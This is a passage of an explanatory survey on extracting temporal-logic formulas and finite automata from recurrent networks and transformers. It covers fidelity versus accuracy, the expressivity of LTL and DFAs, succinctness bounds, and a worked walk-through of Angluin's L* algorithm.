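# Extracting temporal-logic formulas and automata from neural networks: how to do it, and how to weigh size, fidelity and computation time

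## Networks that classify sequences, and the formulas and automata that explain them

Some neural networks take a sequence of symbols, such as the characters of an e-mail address or the messages of a communication protocol, and answer yes or no. They compute the answer by arithmetic on vectors of real numbers, and a person can learn little from those numbers about which sequences get a yes. One branch of research therefore approximates the trained network with a temporal-logic formula or a finite automaton, which a person can read and a program can analyse. A temporal-logic formula states a condition on the order in which symbols occur. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the sequence symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it depending on the state it ends in.

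### Words, languages and networks

This section uses terms from formal language theory. An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A word is a finite sequence of symbols from Σ, and a language is any set of words. Over the alphabet {*a*, *b*, *c*}, for example, *cab* is a word, and the set of all words containing the symbol *a* is a language. A symbol can also stand for a class of inputs. In *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, Ghosh and Neider (2020) represented e-mail addresses with four symbols, one each for letters, digits, the @ sign and the dot.

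A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a word one symbol at a time and summarizes what it has read in a state vector h. Each symbol enters as a vector x, often with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. From a fixed initial state h₀, the network applies the same function g at every step, so that hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In the original design, the Elman network, g(h, x) = tanh(Wx + Uh + b), and training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b. A classifier f then maps the final state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). For the word cab, the network computes h₁ from h₀ and c, h₂ from h₁ and a, and h₃ from h₂ and b, then outputs f(h₃). Together, g and f form an RNN acceptor, and its language is the set of words for which it outputs 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) observe in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* that such a network is already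 a deterministic state machine, but possibly one with infinitely many states, so a finite automaton may be unable to match it exactly.

A transformer, the dominant architecture in language processing, has no recurrent connection that carries a state from one symbol to the next. Its attention mechanism lets all earlier symbols directly affect the vector that determines the answer. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore describe the network as corresponding to an automaton's whole run over a word rather than to its individual steps.

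### A small automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states. Its transition function gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA accepts a word if its run on that word ends in an accepting state.

An automaton with three states can recognize the words over {a, b, c} that contain an a immediately followed by b. It starts in state 0, where a leads to state 1, and b and c lead back to state 0. State 1 means that the latest symbol was an a. From there, another a keeps the automaton in state 1, c returns it to state 0, and b takes it to state 2. State 2 is the only accepting state, and the automaton stays there whatever follows, because later symbols cannot undo the match. On caab, the automaton passes through states 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and accepts. On acb, it passes through 0, 1, 0, 0 and rejects.

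### Linear temporal logic on finite words

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the same language in one line: F(a ∧ X b). Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and its standard interpretation concerns sequences that never end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined in 2013 what changes when they do. The grammar stays the same:

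φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here a is any symbol of the alphabet, ¬ is "not", ∨ is "or", X is "next" and U is "until". The meaning of a formula depends on a position in the word. For a word of length n and a position i between 1 and n:

- a holds at i if the i-th symbol is a;
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∨ ψ holds at i if at least one of φ and ψ does;
- X φ holds at i if i < n and φ holds at i + 1;
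- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every position from i up to j − 1.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 1. "And" (∧) and "implies" (→) have their usual definitions. The temporal operators F ("at some point") and G ("always") are also abbreviations, with F φ short for true U φ and G φ short for ¬F ¬φ.

The first example is F(a ∧ X b). The word cab satisfies it because position 2 holds a and position 3 holds b. The word acb does not, because c comes between a and b, and bca does not, because nothing follows its only a.

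The formula G(a → X b) requires a b immediately after every a. The word abcab satisfies it, and so does cc, because it contains no a. The word aab fails at its first a, and abca fails at its last a, because X b requires a next position and there is none.

A word satisfies a U b if it begins with zero or more a's followed by a b. The words aab and b satisfy it, and so does abca, because the letters after the first b don't matter. The word acb doesn't satisfy it because a c comes before the first b, and aaa doesn't because it contains no b.

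The condition i < n in the rule for X is easy to overlook. Because of it, even X true is false at the last position, so De Giacomo and Vardi use ¬X true, which holds only there, to identify that position. For the same reason, ¬X b and X ¬b, which are equivalent on infinite sequences, differ at the end of a finite word, where ¬X b is true and X ¬b is false. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that must obey G(low → X charge), which requires it to charge at the next step whenever its battery is low. If the record of its behaviour ends when the battery is low, the record violates the formula, whatever else it contains. Replacing X with the "weak next" operator, which is true at the last position by definition, avoids this.

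Some LTL formulas have a different meaning on finite words than on the infinite sequences familiar from program verification. On an infinite sequence, `G F a` means that `a` recurs forever, and `F G a` means that from some point on every symbol is `a`. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite word both formulas mean that the last symbol is `a`.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the probability that an explanation and the network give the same answer on a word drawn from a stated distribution. Accuracy, which is measured separately, is the probability that an answer matches the true label or the rule the network was meant to learn.

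Suppose someone trains a network to recognise F(a ∧ X b), but the network accepts every word in which a b occurs anywhere after an a. An extraction method returns F(a ∧ F b).

| Word | Intended rule: F(a ∧ X b) | Network | Explanation: F(a ∧ F b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | accept | accept | accept |
| acb | reject | accept | accept |
| ba | reject | reject | reject |
| cc | reject | reject | reject |

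If the four words are equally likely, the explanation has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 75%. The intended rule would instead have a fidelity of 75% and an accuracy of 100%. Both figures also depend on the distribution. If the test set did not include acb, it would not reveal the network's fault, and every score would be 100%.

An extracted automaton can also be more accurate than the network it came from. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 strings of 0s and 1s from a randomly generated ten-state automaton. On all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, the networks usually misclassified less than 1%, and the automaton extracted from them misclassified none. Giles and colleagues presented this as a success, which it was for their aim of recovering an unknown grammar. But the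 automaton does not fully describe the networks, since its output differs from theirs on exactly the strings they misclassify.

Papers do not always distinguish accuracy from fidelity. Ghosh and Neider use "accuracy" for the share of test words on which the explanation and the network agree, which is fidelity. Adriaensen and Maene do distinguish them, noting that if an extracted automaton differs from the target language, either the network failed to learn the language or the extraction failed to capture the network.

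### How much of the network an explanation covers

A global explanation describes the network's answer on every word. This description can become very large because a network may behave differently in different parts of its input space. Ghosh and Neider therefore let the user specify a query region, a set of inputs described by an LTL formula ψ, and look for a formula φ that is true of exactly the words that satisfy ψ and that the network accepts. Their example is a network that accepts words made only of a's and words made only of b's. For the query F a, "words with at least one a", the correct answer is G a, "words made only of a's".

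The formula φ must reject every word outside the region, so it also has to describe the region's boundary. This can make the explanation longer. For a network that has learned F a, the global explanation is F a, while the explanation for the query F b is F a ∧ F b.

Most local explanation methods start from a single input and study the inputs near it. Ghosh and Neider let the user choose the region because, they argue, what counts as a neighbouring sequence depends on the application. An extracted automaton's individual decisions can also be explained. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) argue in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* that an automaton can itself be too complex to understand directly. They compute the smallest sets of characters in a word that account for the automaton's decision, and the smallest changes that would reverse it.

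The methods above start from a trained network, but a network can also be designed to be readable from the start. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes one such design, TLINet, whose layers consist of modules for thresholds, temporal operators and Boolean operators. Training selects the time intervals and chooses between "always" and "eventually" and between "and" and "or". The result is a formula in signal temporal logic, which is similar to LTL but applies to real-valued signals. This design largely removes the question of fidelity, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an ordinary RNN already in use.

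### Who needs such explanations, and what they cost

One user is a person debugging a classifier. Ghosh and Neider trained a network on G(a → X b), which requires every a to be followed immediately by b, until it scored above 99.9% on its test set. Their method extracted a different formula, and its random checks found that the network accepted a word beginning abcabac, in which the third a is followed by c. Their e-mail network scored 99.97% on about 3,800 random words but still accepted some addresses that start with a digit, which the rule for valid addresses forbids. Weiss and colleagues also used extraction to find misclassified words in networks with perfect training and test scores; these words were in neither set. An explanation that merely repeated the intended rule would hide such faults, so high accuracy alone does not make an explanation useful to this user.

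Another user wants to run a model checker, a program that decides whether every run of a finite-state system satisfies a temporal-logic formula. An extracted automaton provides the finite set of states that the model checker needs to explore and that an RNN lacks. An extracted formula can serve as the specification, the model checker's other input. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) calls the lack of usable specifications a major bottleneck, because people still mostly write them by hand and make mistakes. A proof about the automaton carries over to the network only on words where the two agree. At 99% fidelity, they disagree on 1% of words drawn from the test distribution, and those may be the ones that matter.

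Both users have to trade off the explanation's size, its fidelity and the time needed to compute it. An automaton's size is its number of states, and a formula's size, in Ghosh and Neider's work, is its number of distinct sub-formulas. The automaton for "a followed at once by b" has size 3, while the formula F(a ∧ X b), which describes the same language, has size 5, so the two measures can't be compared directly. More states or sub-formulas can capture more of the network's peculiarities. Searching for the smallest adequate formula takes time, as does testing it on more words. Weiss and colleagues found that for some networks their procedure ran for a long time and produced automata of more than 30,000 states. They limited time or size and kept the last automaton proposed before the limit, which by their measurements still agreed well with the network.

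### From the first extracted automata to language-model agents

According to Weiss and colleagues, Cleeremans and others noticed in 1989 that the state vectors of a small RNN trained on a simple language form clusters resembling the states of an automaton. Giles and colleagues extracted automata from such clusters in 1991, and Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated another method at the same conference in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) examined the quality of the extracted rules and how to choose among several automata from one network. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published the first version of a method that queries the network using L\*, a classical algorithm for learning automata, and Mayr and Yovine released a variant that needs no access to the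 network's internal state. In 2020 Ghosh and Neider extracted LTL formulas and compared their approach with Mayr and Yovine's automata. Adriaensen and Maene's method and *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) later adapted L\* to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers short programs from transformers trained on single synthetic tasks, but leaves open whether language models contain anything similar. For agents built on language models, current work starts from logs of their actions. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) learn Markov chains from these logs and can then apply probabilistic model checking to the chains. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build automata of 7 to 43 states for twelve datasets and use them to predict failures. The automata are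 this small because each has one state per type of action plus a start state. They describe recorded behaviour, not the network behind it. On one benchmark, a single automaton built from the logs of four different language models reproduced the runs of all four, and Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the surrounding software shapes the pattern of actions more than the model does.

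## Choosing an explanation language

The user first has to choose whether to extract a temporal-logic formula, a finite automaton, or an automaton that returns numbers. This choice limits how accurate and how small the result can be. Some sets of words have no exact formula, and some have no exact automaton either, so even a perfect extraction method can only approximate a network that accepts them. Other sets have both, but one may be short and the other far too large to write down.

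### Star-free and regular languages

DFAs recognise exactly the languages that regular expressions describe, which are called the regular languages. A regular expression builds a language from single symbols using three operations. Union takes all the words in either of two languages, concatenation joins a word from the first to a word from the second, and the Kleene star allows any number of repetitions, including none. For example, (ab)\* describes the language containing the empty word, ab, abab and so on.

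A star-free expression uses complement ("every word except these") in place of the star. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) gives two similar-looking examples. The language (ab)\* over {a, b} is star-free because it consists of the words that don't begin with b, don't end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The language (aa)\*, an even number of a's and nothing else, is regular but not star-free.

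LTL on finite words defines exactly the star-free languages. Hans Kamp showed in 1968 that temporal logic has the same expressive power as first-order logic over the positions of a word, and Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert showed in 1971 that this first-order logic defines the star-free languages. For instance, the formula a ∧ G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → ¬X b) defines the non-empty words of (ab)\*.

Counter-free automata recognize the same class of languages. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) calls an automaton counter-free if, whenever reading a word several times in a row leads from a state back to itself, reading the word once does too. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) notes that such an automaton can count up to a threshold but cannot count modulo a number. LTL can therefore express "at least three a's" but not "a number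 of a's divisible by three".

### Parity and brackets

A DFA with two states, "even" and "odd", accepts the words over {a, b} with an even number of a's. It starts in "even", which is the accepting state. Each a switches the state and each b leaves it unchanged. On abaa the automaton passes through even, odd, odd, even, odd, and rejects. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) describes this language, parity, as in some sense the simplest regular language that is not counter-free.

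The proof that no LTL formula defines this language depends on how deeply a formula nests its temporal operators. F(a ∧ X b) has nesting depth 2, because X is inside F. Boker and colleagues prove that a formula of depth n has the same truth value on all words that consist only of a's and are longer than n. A formula for parity must have different truth values on words of n + 1 and n + 2 a's, so no LTL formula of any depth can define it.

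The proof is by induction on the formula. Evaluating X φ on a word of i a's means evaluating φ, which is one level less deep, on i − 1 a's. The value of φ U ψ depends on the values of φ and ψ on the word's suffixes, taken in order. By the induction hypothesis, φ and ψ each have the same value on all long suffixes, so only the short suffixes can change the result, and these are the same for every long word.

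A formula can still get parity right up to a fixed length, but it needs deeply nested operators. To be correct on all words of up to 15 symbols, for example, it has to distinguish 14 a's from 15, which takes operators nested at least 14 deep. An extraction method restricted to short formulas will return a much less accurate one. Its low fidelity is then due to the choice of formalism and is little evidence about the network or the method.

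No DFA or LTL formula can recognize the language of balanced parentheses. Because a DFA has finitely many states, it must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets. It then accepts the same continuations in both cases, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. LTL can't express the language either, because it covers only regular languages. Both formalisms suffice if nesting is limited. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) lists the languages of brackets nested at most n deep among the star-free languages. A DFA for such a language needs one state for each current depth from 0 to n and one for failure, which makes 14 states for depth 12. A formula needs temporal operators nested at least n deep. By a more general form of the theorem above, a shallower formula cannot distinguish n opening brackets followed by n closing ones from n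 + 1 opening brackets followed by n closing ones.

### The seven Tomita languages

Much research on automaton extraction uses seven small test languages over 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita devised in 1982. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), only languages 1, 2, 4 and 7 are star-free. The formulas below cover non-empty words, and the state counts include a rejecting state where the automaton needs one.

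| No. | Words in the language | States of the smallest DFA | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | G 1 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 1 ∧ G(1 → X 0) ∧ G(0 → ¬X 0) |
| 3 | an even run of 0s (or none) after every odd run of 1s | 5 | none |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 | ¬F(0 ∧ X(0 ∧ X 0)) |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | none |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | none |
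| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 5 | ¬F(1 ∧ F(0 ∧ F(1 ∧ F 0))) |

Comparing formulas with automata on all seven languages would therefore favor the automata, because LTL cannot express three of them. A comparison on languages defined by LTL formulas has the opposite bias, because it includes no language that LTL cannot express.

### What the network itself can recognise

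LTL can express every star-free language, so it is enough for any type of network that can recognise only those languages. It may not be enough for RNNs, since even simple ones can recognise every regular language. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020), LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a recurrent design with a second state vector) generalised perfectly on all seven Tomita languages, while transformers failed on three, none of which is star-free.

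Theoretical results may explain the transformers' failures. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers* studies a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. Without position encodings, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. Transformers in practice use soft attention, a weighted average over many positions. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) analysed soft attention at fixed numerical precision, again without position encodings, and found a smaller class, the languages definable in LTL with a single temporal operator, "at some earlier position". These are the languages whose smallest DFA never returns to a state it has left. In their experiments, transformers generalised perfectly to longer words on every language in this class and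 consistently made errors on those outside it, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

That criterion excludes some very simple rules, such as F(a ∧ X b). The three-state automaton for this formula goes from state 1 back to state 0 when it reads a c, so a transformer of this kind trained on the rule must make errors on some words. Li and Cotterell point out that the criterion also excludes brackets with a fixed maximum depth. F(a ∧ F b), "an a with a b somewhere after it", meets the criterion. Using a single temporal operator is a severe restriction in general. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) gives the example of words that begin with a and end with b, a language that full LTL can define but neither "earlier" nor "later" can define alone.

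Position encodings change these limits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a hard-attention transformer with r bits for the position can simulate any DFA, including the one for parity, on words of up to 2^r − 1 symbols. LTL may therefore not be enough to explain a transformer that encodes positions, even within the lengths that matter.

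### How large an exact explanation can be

Even where an exact formula exists, it may be much larger than the network. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) measure an object's size by the length of its shortest binary encoding. They prove that there is a family of languages for which fixed-precision transformers with hard attention grow polynomially, while the smallest LTL formulas and RNNs grow exponentially and the smallest finite automata grow doubly exponentially.

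The proof constructs a small transformer that checks a very large counter. It begins with words such as 0000x#0001x#0010x# and so on up to 1111x#, where each x stands for some letter. Each # attends to the previous # and checks that the binary number in its own block is one greater than the number in the previous block. A transformer for N-bit numbers has size polynomial in N, but every word it accepts has 2^N blocks.

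The construction then places many such rows one after another in a single word. A position finds the cell in the same column of the previous row by attending to the most recent block with the same number. The transformer can now check conditions within and between rows, which is enough to check the record of a computation. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that uses 2^n memory cells as a binary counter and stops when every cell holds a 1. Its record contains 2^(2^n) counter values, so the shortest accepted word has at least that many symbols. For n = 5 this is 2^32, more than four billion.

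The lower bounds follow from the length of that word. If an automaton with m states accepts at least one word, it accepts one with fewer than m symbols, because we can cut out any part of the run that leads from a state back to itself. An automaton for this language therefore has more than 2^(2^n) states. An LTL formula of size s translates into an automaton whose number of states is at most exponential in s, so s must grow exponentially with n.

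Every transformer of this kind has an equivalent LTL formula of at most exponential size, whereas an earlier translation gave a doubly exponential one. Converting the exponential-size formula yields a nondeterministic automaton (NFA) of at most doubly exponential size. An NFA may have several possible moves for the same symbol, and making it deterministic can increase its size exponentially again.

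Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that two basic checks on transformers are EXPSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The checks are emptiness (whether a transformer rejects every word) and equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same words). Checking whether a formula matches a transformer exactly is also an equivalence problem, because the formula can be converted into a transformer with only a polynomial increase in size. Even for the formula "false", which no word satisfies, this is as hard as checking emptiness. By contrast, checking whether two DFAs are equivalent takes polynomial time.

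These results apply to hard attention, which is at least as expressive as fixed-precision soft attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of soft-attention transformers open. When they restrict the hard-attention model to one past operator, which gives it the same expressive power that Li and Cotterell found for soft attention, their upper bound for emptiness falls to nondeterministic exponential time, which is still impractical for large networks. The counters are also hand-built worst cases, and evidence on whether training produces such networks is mixed so far. The theorems rule out a guarantee of small exact explanations, but the networks people train may still have small explanations.

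### The state limit for recurrent networks

An RNN on a real computer has finitely many states because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If its state vector has D values of k bits each, it can take at most 2^(kD) settings. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states can represent the network exactly. Their result for RNNs also follows from this bound. If an equivalent automaton needs more than 2^(2^n) states, kD must be at least 2^n, so the RNN must be exponentially large in n.

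This limit on the number of states is too large to be a useful bound on the size of an explanation. A small LSTM with 30 units has two state vectors of 30 values each. With 32-bit numbers, these 60 values take 1,920 bits, so the limit is 2^1920, or about 10^578, states.

Tests on short words could never reveal so many states. Over two symbols there are 65,535 words of at most 15 symbols, counting the empty word, so a network can be in at most 65,535 states after reading them. Networks that have learned a simple rule behave as if they had far fewer states. The LSTMs that generalised perfectly on the Tomita languages gave the same answers on the test words as automata with two to five states, and the automaton that Giles and colleagues extracted reproduced a ten-state target. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from networks trained on languages with small automata. Extraction can also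 produce much larger automata, such as Weiss and colleagues' automata of more than 30,000 states.

### From formula to automaton and back

A user who has a formula may want an automaton, or the reverse, for instance to run a model checker. How difficult the conversion is depends heavily on its direction.

| From | To | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | NFA | exponential |
| LTL | DFA | doubly exponential |
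| LTL with past operators only | DFA | exponential |
| Counter-free DFA | LTL | at most doubly exponential |

The first three rows appear in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024). *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) identifies nested X operators as one cause of the growth, because they can pick out a position counted from the end of the word. The formula F(a ∧ X X ¬X true) holds if the third-last symbol is an a. The word could end after any symbol, so a DFA needs a state for every combination of the last three symbols, which is eight states over {a, b}. For the tenth-last symbol, the formula has seven more X's and the DFA has 1,024 states.

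A DFA can be doubly exponentially larger than an equivalent formula when symbols have several features. Suppose each symbol is a list of m yes-or-no features, so there are 2^m symbols, and take the words whose last symbol has occurred before. A formula can compare some earlier position with the last one, feature by feature, and its length grows linearly with m. A DFA has to distinguish every possible set of symbols read so far, so it needs at least 2^(2^m) states, which is 256 for three features and over four billion for five.

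*LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) compares future and past operators on the mirror image of this language. The mirrored language contains the words whose first symbol occurs again later. It has a formula of linear size with past operators, but any formula with only future operators is exponentially long. Reversing the words reverses the result, so neither set of operators always gives the shorter formula. Past operators still have one advantage, which is that the formula compiles into a DFA of at most exponential size.

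Such examples may be rare among the formulas people use. *DeepDFA* (2026), which builds automata from formulas to train networks with them, describes the resulting DFA as often quite small in practice. That agrees with the Tomita languages, whose four formulas all have DFAs of at most five states.

Much less is certain about translating automata into LTL. A DFA that counts modulo a number has no equivalent LTL formula. For counter-free DFAs, Boker and colleagues cite a translation with at most doubly exponential growth. Bergsträßer and colleagues credit a 1990 construction by Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli with only exponential growth, but Boker and colleagues could not find an explicit proof of the bound this claim depends on. For automata on infinite words, Boker and colleagues prove a triply exponential upper bound and report that nobody has proved that the growth must be more than linear.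 The upper bounds may therefore be large more because proof techniques are weak than because the formulas must be long. Until someone narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds, a user who wants a short formula has good reason to search for one directly instead of extracting an automaton and translating it.

### Choosing the symbols

The alphabet affects the size of an explanation as much as the formalism does. If e-mail addresses are written with the 26 lower-case letters, ten digits, the @ sign and the dot, the alphabet has 38 symbols, and every state of a DFA has 38 outgoing transitions. Ghosh and Neider use four symbols, so each state has four transitions. In a formula, "the address begins with a letter" then needs one symbol instead of a disjunction of 26.

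The merged alphabet can't express differences within a class. If a network that reads individual characters rejects every address containing a q, no formula or automaton over the four classes can describe this. The extraction may also fail to detect it, because each query has to replace the class "letter" with a particular letter, and the network's output depends on which letter is chosen. If the network reads only the four classes, using them in the explanation hides no difference that the network can detect. Data preparation has already removed the differences within each class, so neither the network nor the explanation can distinguish real addresses that differ only in those ways.

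Merging letters is harmless when they act alike in every state. Boker and colleagues observe that an automaton with n states has at most n^n letters that behave differently, since a letter only sends each state to some state. A three-state automaton therefore has at most 27 kinds of letter, however large its alphabet. In the automaton for F(a ∧ X b), for example, c and any further letters act alike, so merging them changes no answer. To check which letters can be merged, one can first run a small-scale extraction over the full alphabet and merge only those whose transitions agree in every state. This check covers only behaviour that the small extraction captured.

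The question is unavoidable for language models because their symbols are the tokens of a large vocabulary. Cho and colleagues' agent automata use types of action as symbols instead of tokens, so they lose any differences between actions of the same type.

Formulas have an advantage over DFAs when each step has several features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible symbols, and a DFA's transition table needs an entry for each one in every state. A formula such as G(low → X charge) uses only two of these features and does not constrain the other eight.

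### Automata that return numbers

Formulas and DFAs give a yes-or-no result for each sequence, but many networks output a probability. Applying a threshold turns the probability into a yes-or-no decision but loses its exact value. A weighted automaton outputs a number, so it doesn't need a threshold. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues, 2024) defines a weighted automaton with n states by a starting vector α, a final vector β and an n × n matrix A for each symbol. The value of the word x₁…xₜ is αᵀ A(x₁) ⋯ A(xₜ) β.

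A DFA is a special case of a weighted automaton. To represent parity, let α and β both be (1, 0), let the matrix for a swap the two entries of the vector, and let the matrix for b leave them unchanged. The value is then 1 if the number of a's is even and 0 otherwise. If the matrix for b instead halves both entries, a word with an even number of a's and three b's gets the value 1/8, whereas a DFA can only accept or reject a word. Hidden Markov models, a standard statistical model of sequences, are also weighted automata.

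Extracting weighted automata from transformers is at an early stage. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) rewrite the attention computation as a recurrent network with running totals, then fit a weighted automaton to that network's outputs on words up to a chosen length. The method fills a table with a row and a column for every such word, so with four symbols and a maximum length of ten, the table has about 1.4 million rows and as many columns. The method covers only single-layer transformers. The recurrent network also needs the last position's attention query from the start, before it has read the symbol that determines that query.

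Weighted automata are also harder to read than DFAs. A DFA is in one state at a time, so a person can trace its run on the diagram. In a weighted automaton, the value of a word is the sum of the contributions of all paths, and some weights may be negative.

### Matching the formalism to the task

An LTL formula suits a user who wants to read a condition on the order of events or give it to a model checker as a specification, especially when each step has many features and only a few matter. LTL can't express a rule that requires counting modulo a number. A user who doesn't know whether the rule requires this can first extract a DFA, minimize it, and look for a word that leads from a state back to itself only after two or more repetitions. If there is such a word, no LTL formula can match the DFA exactly.

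A DFA is the safer first choice for an RNN, which may have learned to count in this way. A program can also compare two DFAs, such as those from two versions of a network, in polynomial time, whereas even checking whether an LTL formula has any satisfying word is PSPACE-complete and so probably needs more than polynomial time. A DFA can process a sequence as it arrives, with one table lookup per symbol. However, the number of states can explode when the rule depends on many features or on distances from the end of the word.

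A weighted automaton is harder to read, but it is worth using when the probabilities themselves matter, for example when checking whether two language models assign similar probabilities to the same texts. If a classifier's users see only "accept" or "reject", they don't need the weights.

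## Extracting an automaton from a network

The main methods for extracting a DFA from a network build on L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown regular language. L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the language contains a given word. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton, the hypothesis, accepts exactly the language. If it doesn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a word on which the two differ. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the trained network on the word. Equivalence queries are hard because they concern infinitely many words, and extraction methods differ mainly in how they approximate the answer.

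### L\* step by step

L\* records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix. A cell contains 1 if the language includes the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. The upper part holds the prefixes that stand for states, and the lower part holds their one-symbol extensions, which determine the transitions. Two prefixes with identical rows count as the same state until a new column separates them.

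L\* can build a hypothesis only from a table that is closed and consistent. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, define the two properties as follows:

- A table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that doesn't exist yet, and L\* moves the prefix in question to the upper part.
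- A table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is added to both. Otherwise one state would need two different successors for the same symbol, and L\* adds a column that separates the two prefixes.

An example is the language of all words over {a, b} that contain ab. The table starts with the empty word, written ε, as its only upper prefix and only suffix. None of the words ε, a and b is in the language, so every cell is 0. The table is closed and consistent, and the hypothesis has a single state that rejects every word.

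The equivalence query returns the counterexample ab. L\* adds this word and its prefixes to the upper part of the table, which now contains ε, a and ab. The rows for ε and a are both 0. Appending b to each gives the words b and ab, whose rows are 0 and 1, so the table is inconsistent. L\* repairs it by adding the suffix b as a second column.

| Part | Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix b |
|---|---|---|---|
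| upper | ε | 0 | 0 |
| upper | a | 0 | 1 |
| upper | ab | 1 | 1 |
| lower | b | 0 | 0 |
| lower | aa | 0 | 1 |
| lower | aba | 1 | 1 |
| lower | abb | 1 | 1 |

The upper part now has three different rows, so the next hypothesis has three states. The row for ε is the start state, and the row for ab is the accepting state because its entry under ε is 1. The other rows give the transitions. The prefix b has the same row as ε, so the automaton stays in the start state when it reads b. The prefix aa has the same row as a, so a second a also leaves the state unchanged. Both aba and abb have the same row as ab, so the automaton never leaves the accepting state. The second equivalence query finds no difference, and L\* stops after using the answers for 11 different words.

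The table was always closed in this example. For the language (ab)\*, the first table is not closed, because the rows for a and b contain 0 and the only upper row, ε, contains 1.

### What L\* guarantees

Mascherbauer and Aichernig programmed L\* in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and proved theorems about the program itself. Earlier proofs were on paper and separate from the software in use. The theorems show that if the language is regular and every counterexample from an equivalence query is genuine, L\* terminates and its result has no more states than the smallest DFA for the language. The result is certain to be correct only if the equivalence query also never confirms a wrong hypothesis.

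Their example program answers equivalence queries by testing 500 random words of ten symbols. This meets the first demand but not the second, because random words can miss a difference. The same is true of most tests on a neural network. A missed counterexample leaves the automaton too simple, never too large. If the network's language isn't regular, L\* may run forever.

The running time of L\* is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. Long counterexamples slow it down because every prefix becomes a row in its table. In one experiment by Weiss and colleagues, a counterexample of 57 symbols kept L\* from completing another hypothesis before the 400-second limit.

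### Refining a partition of the state space

Weiss and colleagues approximate equivalence queries by looking at the RNN's state vectors. They divide the space of possible vectors into cells and treat each cell as a state of a finite automaton. The first vector that reaches a cell determines whether the cell accepts and where each symbol leads. Their procedure then runs this automaton and the L\* hypothesis in parallel and looks for conflicts:

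- If the network and the hypothesis give different answers for a word, the word is a counterexample and goes to L\*.
- If two words reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis, either the hypothesis is wrong or the cell is too coarse. The hypothesis is minimal, so there is a suffix for which it accepts one word and rejects the other. The procedure appends this suffix to both words and runs the network on them. If the network contradicts the hypothesis, L\* receives a counterexample. If it doesn't, the network really does distinguish the two words, and the procedure splits the cell.

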